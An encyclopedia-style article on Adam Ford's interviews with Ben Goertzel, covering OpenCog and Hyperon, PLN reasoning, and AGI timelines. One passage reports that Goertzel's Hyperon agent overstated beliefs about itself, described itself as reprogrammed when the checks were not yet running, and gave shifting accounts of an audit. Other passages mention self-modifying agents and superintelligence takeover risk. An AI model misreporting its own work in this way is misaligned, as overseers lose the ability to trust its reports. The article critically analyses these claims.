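# Adam Ford's interviews with Ben Goertzel on artificial general intelligence and the singularity

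## What Ford and Goertzel recorded, 2011 to 2026

Adam Ford is an Australian futurist who organises conferences and films interviews with scientists and philosophers. Ben Goertzel is an American AI researcher, trained as a mathematician, who has spent most of his career trying to build a machine that can think as broadly as a person. Their earliest listed interview dates from May 2011. The latest recording is a debate Ford moderated for Future Day 2026, part of an annual celebration he convenes on 1 March. In between, Ford has asked Goertzel how a machine with human-like breadth of thought might work and what would happen to people once it existed. Much of the material belongs to Science, Technology & the Future, the name Ford uses for his website, his video channel and a Melbourne events group.

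Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with at least the general intelligence of a capable human, able to handle problems nobody built it for. A program that only plays chess does not qualify. Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over* credits Goertzel as "the pioneering mind behind the term", which slightly overstates his role. Peter Voss, another AI developer, told an interviewer from Intel that he, Goertzel and Shane Legg chose the phrase together while looking for a book title, and he dated the book to 2002.

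Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond that of any human. The singularity is a period in which machine intelligence drives change too fast for humans to foresee or direct. 33rd Square's *Adam Ford on The Technological Singularity* (2013) traces the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the mid-1950s of accelerating technology that seemed to approach an "essential singularity in the history of the race". The novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised the term. People who expect a singularity usually have an "intelligence explosion" in mind, in which a machine cleverer than its makers designs a better machine, which then designs a better one. This process may run very quickly.

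The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, argues that AGI is likely to destroy humanity by default. Goertzel rejects this argument, although he was once the institute's director of research. 33rd Square's *Ben Goertzel At TEDx Hong Kong* (2013) mentions that former role and lists him as an adviser to the institute. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) also introduces him as a former director of research there.

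### Two careers in the same movement

Goertzel has usually held several jobs at once. In June 2011, a month after the first Ford interview, he was chairman of Humanity+, which promotes using technology to extend human abilities. According to *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011), he also ran the AI company Novamente and the bioinformatics company Biomind, led the OpenCog project and was a research professor at Xiamen University in China. OpenCog is an open-source attempt at AGI, begun in 2008. *Ben Goertzel*, a profile from the Czech robotics and informatics institute CIIRC, names him as its main architect.

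He moved to Hong Kong that year. There he became chief science officer of Aidyia, a financial prediction firm, and later chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, where he led the software team behind the humanoid robot Sophia. He also founded SingularityNET, a blockchain-based network for AI services. According to a biography in Skeptic, he moved to an island near Seattle in 2020. The biography lists him as head of the SingularityNET Foundation, the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society, and as chair of Humanity+. So when Goertzel discusses OpenCog's prospects with Ford, he is discussing his own project and has an interest in it looking promising.

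Ford has a master's degree in information technology from RMIT University in Melbourne and works as a data architect and analyst. Skepticon, an Australian sceptics' convention, describes him as a "grass roots journalist" who is making a documentary about preparing for AI. By September 2013 he had put more than 500 interviews and lectures on YouTube, sat on the board of Humanity+ and founded its Australian branch. 33rd Square, a technology blog that followed his work, also credits him with organising the first Singularity Summit outside the Singularity Institute's main series. That November he held a conference in Melbourne called Science, Technology & the Future. The events group of the same name now lists 153 past events.

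Ford was therefore never an outside reporter on this subject. In 2013 he was a director of Humanity+ while Goertzel was its vice chair.

### The recordings

Goertzel's own list of his talks and interviews, which he calls partial, ends in August 2013. It is the best record of the early years. The evidence for later recordings comes mostly from Ford's posts and event announcements.

| Date | Place or event | Format | Subject |
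|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | Not listed | Interview in seven parts | Parts numbered, without separate titles |
| 10 December 2011 | Hong Kong | Interview | "Singularity 101" |
| 10 December 2011 | Hong Kong | Interview | "About OpenCog" |
| 10 December 2011 | Hong Kong | Interview | OpenCog and its development in Asia |
| 10 December 2011 | Hong Kong | Informal interview | Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of later revival |
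| April 2013 | Not listed | Interview | Objections to mind uploading |
| 2013 (reported 11 September) | AGI-13 conference, Beijing | Interview | Probability theory, embodiment, deep learning, OpenCog |
| July 2014 (posted) | Not listed | Video with Hugo de Garis, format unclear | The singularity |
| August 2017 | Public event beside AGI-17, Melbourne | Talk and panel | AI in society: ethics, safety, governance |
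| August 2017 (published later) | AGI-17 conference, Melbourne | Conference talk | A general theory of general intelligence |
| October 2020 (posted) | Released first as audio | Interview | GPT-3, understanding and meaning |
| April 2022 | Stepping Into the Future, online | Talk | Conference theme: AI and the pace of innovation |
| Future Day 2025 | Future Day | Moderated conversation with de Garis | AGI and the singularity |
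| Future Day 2026 | Future Day | Moderated debate with de Garis | Whether humans should accept second place to machines |

There are probably more interviews. By August 2017 Ford had linked to a YouTube playlist of his Goertzel interviews from a Meetup announcement, and it may well include recordings that neither man lists elsewhere. Other people also filmed at the events both men attended. The philosopher David Chalmers, in his list of *conversations, debates, and panels*, includes a video of himself with Goertzel, James Newton-Thomas and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro at the Australian Singularity Summit in Melbourne in August 2011, but he does not name Ford as its maker.

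Eight of the recordings in the table are one-to-one interviews, counting the seven parts of May 2011 as one. Seven of them date from 2011 to 2013. 33rd Square's *Ben Goertzel On Aspects of Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) describes the last of these seven, in which Goertzel explained why he thinks human-like intelligence needs a body. The eighth, recorded seven years later, is about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Because most of the interviews predate large language models, anyone using the series to follow Goertzel's opinions through the 2020s has to rely mainly on talks and debates, where Ford has less control over the questions.

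Goertzel spoke twice in Melbourne in 2017, to different audiences. The AGI Society held its annual research conference, AGI-17, there from 15 to 18 August, and ran a free public evening alongside it with Ford's group and the Victorian branch of the Australian Skeptics. Goertzel's talk that evening was titled "AGI Will Obsolete Human Life As We Know It -- Thank Goodness". Three other AI researchers, Peter Cheeseman, Joscha Bach and Marcus Hutter, gave talks of about the same length. Bach's title referred to reasons to be concerned about "something nobody knows how to build". All four then sat on a panel, which Ford later posted in *AI in Society*. The panel belongs with the debates because the other speakers could respond to Goertzel.

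Ford attached the abstract of a paper that Goertzel released in 2021 to *Ben Goertzel — Approaches Towards a General Theory of General AI*, the 2017 video of Goertzel's talk to the research conference. The abstract mentions OpenCog Hyperon, the later rebuild of OpenCog. A viewer who took it for a summary of the talk could easily credit Goertzel in 2017 with things he wrote four years later. Ford also often releases recordings well after the event. His blog feed (2023) includes a panel on home technology that he filmed at a Melbourne conference in 2011 and released in June 2020. The feed is also the source of the date for the GPT-3 interview, 2 October 2020, which is when Ford posted the audio. Because the subject moves quickly, a safe citation gives the dates of both the event and the upload.

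IEET's *Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is the weakest entry. It describes Ford interviewing only Hugo de Garis, about the stakes of building strong AI, though the video title also names Goertzel. De Garis formerly headed an artificial brain laboratory at Xiamen and wrote *The Artilect War*, a book about whether humanity should build "artilects", his word for godlike machine minds. He later became Goertzel's regular opponent in Ford's events. He and Goertzel had worked together in Xiamen in 2009 and co-edited a journal issue on artificial brains.

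### What a returning interviewer can get, and what he may miss

Because Goertzel keeps coming back, the series is a dated record of his views. He described OpenCog to Ford in 2011 and again in 2013, and in 2020 he discussed a system with a quite different design that had just impressed many people. He could not revise the earlier recordings to suit the later ones. This is an advantage over a memoir or a single long interview, in which a speaker can tidy up the history of his opinions.

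Ford also interviews several guests on the same subject. Three weeks before he posted the GPT-3 interview with Goertzel, he posted one with Bach that runs for more than two hours. Ford's list of topics for the Bach interview includes what AI was still missing, whether GPT-3's words had any connection to the things they stand for, whether it understood causes, and whether a machine could "deepfake" understanding. The interview with Goertzel covered understanding, meaning and, again, what was missing. A viewer can compare the two men's answers to nearly the same questions, which is hard to do with interviews by different hosts.

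It is less certain how hard Ford presses Goertzel, because he shares several of Goertzel's main assumptions. In his write-up of the 2025 conversation, Ford says they both expect a good chance of a positive long-term outcome. Lifeboat Foundation's *How Superintelligent AI Will Likely Transform Our Future* (2022), which announces one of Ford's own talks, quotes him as expecting progress in AI to be "explosive" and more significant than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He can ask better-informed questions than a general reporter would, but he has little reason to spend an hour on whether AGI is possible at all, or on whether the optimism is based on anything more than temperament.

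The interview of April 2013 shows Ford's method working reasonably well. Its subject was mind uploading, the idea of transferring a person's mind to a computer. George Dvorsky, a writer on futurism, had published an article arguing that it would probably never happen, and Goertzel (2013), in *Countering Objections to Mind Uploading*, answered all eight of Dvorsky's objections in the order of the article. Several were philosophical:

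- that no computer can carry out what a brain does;
- that science will never explain why brain activity comes with experience (the "hard problem" of consciousness), or how separate brain processes make up one unified experience (the "binding problem");
- that mind is a basic feature of all matter, or else something separate from the body altogether.

The remaining three were practical: that developing the technology would be unethical, that nobody could ever be sure an upload had worked, and that uploaded minds would be open to hacking and abuse.

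The interview went through the critic's list in order, which is a decent way to keep a guest from quietly dropping the awkward items. But Goertzel had his answers ready, because he had already written a reply to the article for *H+ Magazine*, and the interview expanded on it. The critic, Dvorsky, was also a director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Goertzel was a fellow.

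In the 2026 debate, Ford raised a better example of a question that might trouble Goertzel. The announcement bills Ford as "moderator/provocateur", but he doesn't have a chapter of his own until almost 49 minutes in, according to the chapter times in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds*. Before that, de Garis opened for more than 21 minutes, Goertzel replied for 14, and the two argued for another 11. Ford then took about four minutes to raise the moral motivation of AI, and soon afterwards Goertzel spent more than nine on whether a superintelligence would be indifferent or compassionate.

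Ford campaigns on the subject of moral motivation. In an essay for Science, Technology & the Future, he distinguishes knowing facts that bear on ethics, reasoning well from values and judging wisely in a particular case from being moved to act on any of these. He argues that an AI could plausibly beat humans at the first three without anything like motivation. He thinks a lack of motivation also explains most human wrongdoing, since people often know what is right and fail to do it. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that a very intelligent machine will also be kind, because more intelligence does not obviously supply the motivation. Ford still sympathises with that hope, and in the same essay he complains of a taboo against saying that AI "might turn out to be more moral than us".

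Other hosts have used less gentle formats. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira billed the conversation as a debate about AI doom and asked Goertzel why he is so optimistic that superintelligence will be beneficial. In Ford's series, open opposition has come mainly from other guests, above all de Garis, who agrees with Goertzel that godlike machines are coming but disagrees with him about the consequences. None of the listed recordings names a representative of MIRI as Goertzel's opponent.

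## Goertzel's theory of intelligence and the OpenCog design

Goertzel discussed OpenCog in several early interviews with Ford, but he explains the theory behind it most fully in his papers, where he starts from a definition of intelligence and works towards a piece of software.

### Complex goals in complex environments

Goertzel defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. A chess program does not meet this definition because it has a single, simple goal and a small, simple environment. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) quotes a 2023 talk in which he traces the definition to his 1991 book *The Structure of Intelligence* and adds that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a related formal definition in about 2007.

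Goertzel defines "complex" using a view of the mind that he calls patternism. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) equates complexity with having a rich variety of patterns. A pattern is, roughly, a description simpler than the thing it describes. For example, one tile plus the instruction "repeat" describes a whole wall of wallpaper. On this view, a mind is the set of patterns within a system and between the system and its surroundings. An intelligent system also looks for patterns in itself, especially patterns that show which actions tend to achieve which goals in which situations.

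Goertzel told Shapira that he read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in about 1980 and found in it the idea of the mind as a collection of patterns. He took the idea that minds form habits, so that a pattern which has appeared for a while becomes more likely to appear again, from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Goertzel adds several processes of his own. Useful patterns combine into new ones, attention spreads from a pattern to others associated with it, and one part of the network becomes a rough picture of the whole. That picture serves as the system's sense of self.

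Goertzel insists that patternism is "not vacuous", because it gives a designer definite questions to ask: how does a system represent patterns, which ones does it learn easily, and how does it examine itself? But a designer could answer those questions with very different systems, including a large neural network, so patternism by itself gives little reason to prefer OpenCog.

In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Dr. Ben Goertzel Discusses*, Goertzel considers a mathematical definition of intelligence that covers every goal and every environment a computer could in principle represent. Humans do poorly by this definition. He says he couldn't run a maze in 750 dimensions, let alone prove a randomly generated theorem 10,000 characters long. A junction in a 750-dimensional grid can have up to 1,500 directions to choose from, compared with at most six in three dimensions, and human spatial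 intuition is no use there.

If every environment counts equally, most of the score comes from environments like a maze in 750 dimensions, and a person and a dog would both score close to zero. Legg and Hutter's version gives more weight to environments with short descriptions, but that doesn't help much because a few lines of code can describe such a maze.

Goertzel accepts the low score. He told Shapira that a cheetah runs very fast, but nobody thinks it is the fastest runner physics allows, and he sees no reason to expect more of the human brain. He judges actual machines informally, by whether they can make leaps beyond their training and programming about as well as people do. The mathematical definition works better as an ideal scale than as a test anyone could run. He also became less attached to it after reading the philosopher David Weinbaum, who holds that an intelligent system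 may drop its goals and form new ones.

### One network, several ways of thinking

With unlimited computing power, a machine could in theory achieve complex goals by brute force, and mathematicians have described idealised agents that do so. Real machines have limited time and memory, so Goertzel concludes that they need specialised kinds of memory for facts, skills, sensations, past episodes, goals and attention, each with its own way of learning. OpenCog's design puts most of this into one shared store, the Atomspace.

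The Atomspace is a network of nodes and links, both of which the developers call Atoms. A node might stand for "cup", and a link might record that cups are containers. Links can connect more than two nodes. They can also point to other links or to whole regions of the network, so the system can store a statement about another statement, such as "Anna doubts that the cup is metal".

Atoms have a truth value and an attention value. The truth value consists of a strength, which is an estimated probability, and a confidence, which reflects how much evidence supports the estimate. The attention value indicates how much processing an Atom should get now and whether it should stay in memory.

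Four methods work on this network:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) combine existing links into new ones and calculate their truth values.
- Evolutionary program learning, in a component named MOSES, searches for short programs that perform a task. It scores a population of candidates, builds a statistical model of what the good ones have in common, and generates new candidates from the model.
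- Attention allocation works like a small economy. Atoms earn importance by being useful and pass some of it along their links. Without it, logic would soon be overwhelmed, since 1,000 links give nearly a million ordered pairs of premises to try.
- Neural networks recognise patterns in images, sound and other raw data, and their output can enter the Atomspace as labels with probabilities attached.

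### A worked inference

PLN's deduction rule shows what the truth values are for. The rule goes from "A implies B" and "B implies C" to "A implies C", where none of the implications has to be certain. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives the standard version:

s(AC) = s(AB)s(BC) + (1 − s(AB))(s(C) − s(B)s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

Here s(AB) is the probability that an A is also a B, and s(B) is the proportion of all objects under discussion that are Bs. For example, let A be the animals in one enclosure of a wildlife park, B the birds in the park, and C the animals in the park that can fly. Birds make up 80% of the animals in the enclosure and 20% of those in the whole park, so s(AB) = 0.8 and s(B) = 0.2. In the park, 90% of the birds and 30% of all animals can fly, so s(BC) = 0.9 and s(C) = 0.3.

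The first part of the rule covers the birds in the enclosure and gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second part covers the other animals there. Flying birds make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the park, which leaves 0.12 for flying animals that aren't birds. Non-birds make up 0.8 of the park, so 0.12 / 0.8 = 15% of them can fly. Non-birds make up 20% of the enclosure, so they add 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. The total is 0.75, so an animal picked at random from the enclosure has an estimated 75% chance of being able to fly.

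This answer assumes what Goertzel describes as A and C being independent within B. Here, that means the enclosure's birds are as likely to fly as other birds in the park. The algebra also requires A and C to be independent outside B. If all the birds in the enclosure are penguins, the true figure falls to about 0.03. If its birds are typical but its other animals are all bats, the figure rises to 0.92. The rule gives 0.75 in all these cases because its inputs don't change.

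Goertzel describes an alternative rule, which represents concepts as circles in a space of features, as crude, but he says the independence assumption is "arguably even more crude". The alternative gives 0.72 for the same premises. The standard rule also gives roughly 0.72 if there is no good estimate of how common birds and flying animals are, because its second part then carries little information. The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a rival design by the AI researcher Pei Wang, doesn't use such base rates and gives about 0.73. In this example, the choice of rule matters far less than whether the enclosure is typical.

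Base rates also depend on context. Goertzel points out that "cat" is a more probable category than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but less probable in cosmology. PLN therefore has to take account of the context it is reasoning in. Confidence shrinks as an argument gets longer. In the paper's simplest approximation, the confidence of a conclusion is the product of the confidences of its premises, so an argument from ten premises, each held with confidence 0.9, ends with a confidence of about 0.35. Such a system often has to find new evidence, because further reasoning from the old evidence won't help.

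### When one method gets stuck

Cognitive synergy is Goertzel's idea that when one method gets stuck, others sharing the same memory can help it. For example, a household robot might have to decide whether a mug can go in the microwave. Its logic component has stored the fact that metal sparks in microwaves, but not what the mug is made of, and it could go on combining other facts without reaching an answer. In Goertzel's design, the missing fact should prompt a request to the vision network, which labels the mug "metal" with a strength of 0.9. The logic component can then deduce that the mug should not go in the microwave.

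Logic can also help the vision network. If the network can't tell polished steel from shiny ceramic, logic may supply the fact that the mug came out of a box of camping gear. Later the robot might need to use MOSES to learn a general program for sorting kitchenware. Thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion combinations, but attention values left over from earlier inferences could direct MOSES to try the material first.

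Goertzel wants the methods to share unfinished work as well as finished answers, and he requires each one to recognise when it lacks the information to continue. He also says that the methods must work much better together than they would separately. Only experiments can establish whether a system meets that last condition. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) expresses the idea of synergy in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate to one another, but a formal statement of synergy is not evidence that a particular system has it.

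Sharing can also spread errors. If the vision network mistakes ceramic for steel and assigns high confidence to the result, the logic component will build on the error. OpenCog's methods can only make up for each other's failures if their confidence values are reasonably accurate.

### From OpenCog to Hyperon

OpenCog is the third of four successive systems. The first, Goertzel's Webmind (1997–2001), was meant to run as a society of software agents spread over the internet. The second, the Novamente Cognition Engine (2001–2008), moved the knowledge into a central Atomspace, and its developers released much of the code as OpenCog in 2008.

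By about 2020 OpenCog had become hard to scale up and use. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a library for neural networks, but Goertzel and colleagues report that OpenCog was considerably slower than modern neural software, especially on graphics chips. Several OpenCog developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch as Hyperon.

Hyperon keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are pieces of the network. A simple program stores the facts that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot, then searches for anything that fits "x is a robot" and finds Sophia. Because rules and facts have the same form, the system can search its own rules, reason about them and rewrite them. It couldn't inspect ordinary Python code this way. Hyperon is also meant to run across many machines, including the blockchain infrastructure around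 SingularityNET.

Goertzel had long thought that AGI researchers should resist the temptation to invent a language. He had seen people spend 30 years on the language and never get to the AGI. He says his team is in a better position because it has built several prototypes and so already knows what it wants to program.

These systems have achieved modest results. Goertzel and colleagues credit Novamente with limited practical use, mostly in language processing and signal analysis. Goertzel wrote in 2021 that the experiments with all these systems had aimed more at understanding AGI than at impressive practical results. *ActPC-Geom* (2025) proposes a way to make neural networks learn continuously and to combine them with symbolic reasoning. It is a plan for future work, and the Hyperon agent that Goertzel described in 2026 did not yet use this kind of learning.

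That agent, named Max Botnick, runs on a system called OmegaClaw. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls OmegaClaw the first product of the Hyperon work that an average person can easily chat with. An ordinary language model handles the conversation, and a thin layer of Hyperon adds long-term memory and some reasoning. The agent keeps working between conversations and can change its own code.

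The post describes a conversation about honesty between Goertzel and the agent. Goertzel had argued in a 30-page paper, written with help from several language models, that sufficiently reflective machines rarely gain from deceiving themselves or others. The agent objected that this assumed a machine could detect its own dishonesty. It cited an earlier audit in which it had overstated five of seven beliefs about itself and hadn't noticed until a colleague challenged it. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem that no finite penalty for dishonesty will make a machine avoid contradictions between separate parts of its memory if it has no way to detect them. He also added scheduled checks that run whether or not the machine suspects a problem.

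This exchange is interesting, but it is weak evidence for Hyperon. According to the post's subtitle, the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly", but in the last message Goertzel quotes from it on the subject, the agent says the new checks are not yet running in its continuous loop. The agent also changes its account of the audit, saying first that the outside challenge caught the five overstated beliefs and later that the challenge caught two of seven. Language models often make up such details. Goertzel says the agent has more "sense of a there there" than a plain chatbot, but he reports no trial of the same language model without the Hyperon layer. Good language models can already read a technical paper and find a hole in it, so we can't tell from the post how much Hyperon contributed.

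### The case against relying on language models

Goertzel's main argument about language models, made in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023), is that they are "closed-scope" systems. They can do a wider range of tasks than any one person, but only tasks with examples in their training data. He expects them to fail when a situation differs fundamentally from those examples. He argues that people are more open-ended, which is why the internet is full of things that nobody knew how to do a century ago.

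Goertzel's list of weaknesses includes invented facts, poor models of the world, trouble with long chains of reasoning, banal creative work and a lack of goals of their own. He attributes many of them to the models' basic design, and concludes that gradual improvement won't produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power. But he finds the models surprisingly good at everyday ethical reasoning.

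Goertzel thinks language models could be an important component of an AGI. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 211*, he says the real question about a hybrid system is which kind of representation and learning has the central role. In his 2023 paper, he counts a system in which a language model directs other tools as a language-model system. His argument therefore still applies to a chatbot with a calculator or a database added, as long as the language model directs the system.

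The mathematics of 2026 is a serious problem for the closed-scope claim. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a computer-checkable version. If P and NP differ, as is widely believed, the result implies that no efficient method can improve even slightly on the standard approximations for many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her assessment is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's charge of banality.

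He could reply that proving theorems is a familiar task with many examples online. But if the closed scope includes finding new ideas for any kind of problem people have written about, it covers most of science, and we can infer little about the models' limits from calling it closed. He could also argue that the prover was more than a language model, but that would help him only if some other part had the central role.

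His point about goals holds up better. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that over ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, among other results. According to the article, human researchers still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and must interpret the results.

Models' results on less tidy research also give Goertzel some support, because they resemble what he predicted. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, although two did reach a contractor's level at analysing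 a data centre. The contrast with mathematics may arise because a proof checker automatically rejects bad attempts, whereas a model gets no comparable feedback when its research report misses the point. If so, better feedback might fix much of the problem without a new architecture.

Results from a test of unfamiliar situations count against Goertzel's view. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which he heads, reports how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore new environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It also took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The society stresses that no generally accepted test for AGI exists, and the benchmark's makers caution that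 a near-perfect score does not prove AGI.

The gap between the two scores fits Goertzel's view that memory matters a great deal. But the better set-up only kept the model's own reasoning available to it, without adding an Atomspace or a logic engine, so the result does not specifically support Hyperon's way of supplying memory.

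## When AGI will arrive and what the singularity would be

Despite his doubts about language models, Goertzel now expects human-level AI in about 2029. He has been forecasting it publicly for about twenty years.

The New Atlantis (2009) describes Goertzel telling the audience at that year's Singularity Summit that his 2006 talk was titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and that he now had seven years left. His ten-year forecast applied only if people really tried.

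By the time of The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, Goertzel's usual answer was "five to 30 years". The transcript is undated, but he already heads SingularityNET in it and says he introduced the term AGI about 15 years earlier, which suggests it dates from the late 2010s. He narrowed the range after chatbots became popular. Koetsier interviewed him for *AGI in 3 to 8 years* in early 2024, days before a conference on beneficial AGI in Panama. Soon afterwards the neurologist Steven Novella criticised a similar forecast in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024). The debate with Shapira probably dates from spring 2026, since Goertzel mentions GPT-5.5 in it and Shapira later discussed it in a broadcast that also promoted LessOnline, a gathering usually held around the start of June.

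| When | Where | Forecast | What would arrive | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Talk | Ten years, if people really try | A "positive singularity" | 2016 |
| October 2009 | Singularity Summit | Seven years left | The same | 2016 |
| Late 2010s | The Jim Rutt Show | 5 to 30 years | AI that copes with as wide a range of contexts as people do | Mid-2020s to late 2040s |
| Early 2024 | Koetsier | 3 to 8 years | A machine as generally intelligent as "a really smart human on their best day" | 2027 to 2032 |
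| Early 2024 | Presentation that Novella criticised | 3 to 8 years, likely by 2030 | Superintelligent AGI | 2027 to 2032 |
| Future Day 2025 | Ford's conversation with Goertzel and de Garis | As little as 3 years | AGI | 2028 at the earliest |
| Probably spring 2026 | Shapira | 2029, possibly 2027 or 2032 | Human-level AGI | 2027 to 2032 |

Only one of these forecasts comes from Ford's series. Goertzel's list of videos gives titles for the 2011 interviews but no forecasts.

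Goertzel's target year for AGI has moved by about 13 years since 2006, but hardly at all since 2024. His window has stayed at 2027 to 2032, so the wait he predicts has fallen from five or six years to about three, rather than staying constant.

Only the 2016 date can be judged so far, and it passed without AGI. Goertzel's defence is that nobody met the condition. According to the episode notes for London Futurists' *Creating Benevolent Decentralized AGI*, he argued that humanity had not "really tried" to put enough resources into AGI. Chace's *Never work with children or animals … or humans* reports the same argument under the heading "We could have had AGI by now if we had tried". Shapira conceded the point.

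The concession was generous, because Goertzel's condition did not specify a budget or number of people. He also seems to have counted down the ten years whether or not anyone was trying. If nobody had started by 2009, he should still have had ten years left. When Shapira raised the old forecast, Goertzel recalled a title about achieving human-level AGI, a more modest event than a positive singularity. He gave several such talks in those years, so he may have been thinking of a different one.

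Goertzel told Shapira that humanity has been really trying to build AGI since ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. Ten years from then is late 2032, the end of his current predicted window for AGI. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2033, he can't attribute the delay to a lack of effort, as he has before.

### The grounds for 2029

Goertzel takes the year from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* projected when growth in computing power would let an ordinary desktop machine or server match a human brain. Kurzweil assumed the software would catch up. Novella objects that rapid growth in one technology during one period doesn't establish a general law of technology. Airliners are no faster than 50 years ago, and the hydrogen economy people expected two decades ago never came.

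Goertzel told Shapira that Kurzweil's curves already allow for human reluctance, because investors have always waited until a technology was proven before putting large sums into it. That explains how Kurzweil could get the date right without predicting the investment boom. It doesn't answer Novella's question of how anyone can tell when a curve is about to flatten.

Goertzel's second reason is the rapid progress of language models. Novella says this repeats the first argument, and points out that Goertzel himself doesn't think these systems lead to AGI. Goertzel made a better version of the argument in his interview with Koetsier. He guessed that transformers, the networks behind language models, might make up 20% of an eventual AGI, and said that the enthusiasm they created had made it much easier to raise money for other approaches. Language models have also proved major theorems since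 Novella wrote his essay, so his doubts about this reason have held up less well than the rest of the essay.

The third ground is Goertzel's own project, Hyperon. Novella found this the most persuasive because it concerned specific engineering, and he thought linking specialised systems was a reasonable way to imitate a brain. But he objected that nobody knew whether general intelligence would emerge from the links or whether the result would "just be a bunch of narrow AIs working in parallel". His objection still stands because Hyperon's results have been modest.

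Novella also objected to Goertzel's remark that AGI might need a quantum computer with a million qubits, calling it "a pretty damning admission". This seems harsh, since forecasters should say how they could be wrong. Novella, who describes himself as a non-expert, guessed that AGI would arrive in 20 to 30 years, between 2044 and 2054.

### Other forecasts at the end of 2026

Goertzel's date no longer looks unusual. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives roughly a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027.

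Erdil's 2040 forecast is for full automation, in which machines take over all work, including physical work, while Goertzel's 2029 forecast requires only one machine with the general intelligence of a very clever person. They may therefore disagree by less than the eleven years between their dates. Even Erdil, the more sceptical guest, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

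Others expect more powerful AI sooner. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Patel, the host, says he expects superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

These are the guests and host of one podcast, so their views don't amount to a survey. Their agreement with Goertzel on the date also doesn't support his explanation for it. That explanation would be wrong if AGI arrived in 2029 because companies kept improving language models.

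### From AGI to superintelligence

Goertzel disagrees with Kurzweil about what happens after AGI. Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045, when a laptop would be more intelligent than the whole human species. Goertzel told Shapira that he expects a significantly superhuman machine six to 12 months after the first AGI, and one far beyond humans a year or two later. If AGI came in 2029, the machine far beyond humans would arrive between about 2030 and 2032.

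He expects the first gains to come from software. Existing programs waste a lot of computing power, and he thinks a human-level AGI could rewrite its own code to run 10 to 100 times more efficiently on the same machines. Over the following year or two, it could adjust chip factories to make processors better suited to AGI, for perhaps another hundredfold gain. Together, these gains would multiply its effective computing power by 1,000 to 10,000 before any new kind of hardware was invented.

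More computing power is not the same as more intelligence. A machine running 100 times faster could do a year's thinking in less than four days, which would be a huge advantage in mathematics or programming. The extra speed would help much less with a question that only a year-long experiment can answer. Novella similarly says that self-improvement depends on hardware and training data as well as better code.

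Erdil is specifically doubtful about the software step. He thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips and data would produce many tenfold gains before stalling.

The speed of AI self-improvement depends heavily on how much each doubling of total research improves the software. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that research speeds up in proportion to the software's efficiency, and that efficiency first doubles after one month. If each doubling of total research doubles efficiency, a hundredfold gain takes under seven months. If each doubling quadruples efficiency, the same gain takes about three months, but if each doubling raises efficiency by only 41%, it takes more than eight years. Goertzel's timetable requires something like the first two cases, and nobody can yet measure which case would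 apply to an AGI.

Goertzel says the jump might take a week without caution, which is the only thing he mentions that would slow it. He says he would be careful about upgrading his own brain with a soldering iron, and he expects an AGI to be similarly tentative about altering itself. But his own example of an arms race suggests that this caution is unreliable. If an American AGI and a Chinese AGI each had to modify itself faster than the other, neither could take the time to be careful.

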